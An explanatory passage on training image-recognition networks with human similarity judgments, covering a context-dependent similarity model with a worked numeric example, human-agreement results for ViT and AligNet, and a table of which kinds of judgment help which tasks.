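The judgments above give each picture a fixed place or label. Born and colleagues instead modelled how a context image changes which pictures seem alike, as when a deer makes people group a horse-drawn cart with a dog instead of a canoe. They first applied a linear correction to a frozen network's representations and scaled each one to length 1. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ is then

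$$s_{ij|c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j$$

where a small trained network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. If $A_c$ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary cosine similarity. Other matrices make some directions count more.

Suppose the first coordinate stands for animals and the second for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If adding the deer as context multiplies the animal coordinate's contribution by 1.6 and the vehicle coordinate's by 0.4, the three pictures keep their coordinates but the similarities become 0.96 and 0.32, so the canoe is now the odd one out.

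The training data contained about a million triplets, each with one person's answer. For an ordinary ViT classifier, agreement with people was 38.6% without correction, 46.0% with a correction that ignored context and 53.9% with one that used it. For the AligNet version of the same network, agreement was 57.9% without a new correction and 67.2% with the one that used context. For this network, AligNet's fine-tuning raised agreement more than context did, and combining the two gave the highest agreement.

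The study did not test classification accuracy, image shifts or perturbations, so it provides no evidence on robustness. An ordinary recognition test also gives the network a single picture with no context. Few-shot learning would suit the method better, because the labelled examples could serve as context. For example, a few pictures of things found in a garage might lead the network to represent a bicycle and a tin of paint as more similar.

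### Which judgments suit which tasks?

Training on any kind of human judgment makes a network give more weight to some differences between images and less to others. This should help when the task depends on the differences people used in their judgments, and can hurt when it depends on differences they ignored.

| Human judgment | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Broad odd-one-out choices, used through a transform or teacher | Broad categories, including unfamiliar subclasses | Little benefit for corrupted pictures |
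| Mid-level likeness (NIGHTS) | Counting and finding particular items | Classifying breeds, flowers, textures and scenes |
| Small distortions (BAPPS) | Predicting how people judge image damage | Little effect on counting or finding items |
| Uncertainty about labels (CIFAR-10H) | More suitable confidence, slightly better accuracy on shifted images | Strong adversarial attacks |
| Similarity in context | Predicting human choices in that context | No tests of robustness |

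Broad judgments are therefore the best supported choice for recognizing new members of a familiar category. A shop that wants to match customers' snapshots to its products would do better to train on NIGHTS. Training on one kind of judgment after the other may not combine their benefits, since fine-tuning on NIGHTS lowered agreement with human judgments on THINGS. A network that does both tasks might need a separate correction for each.
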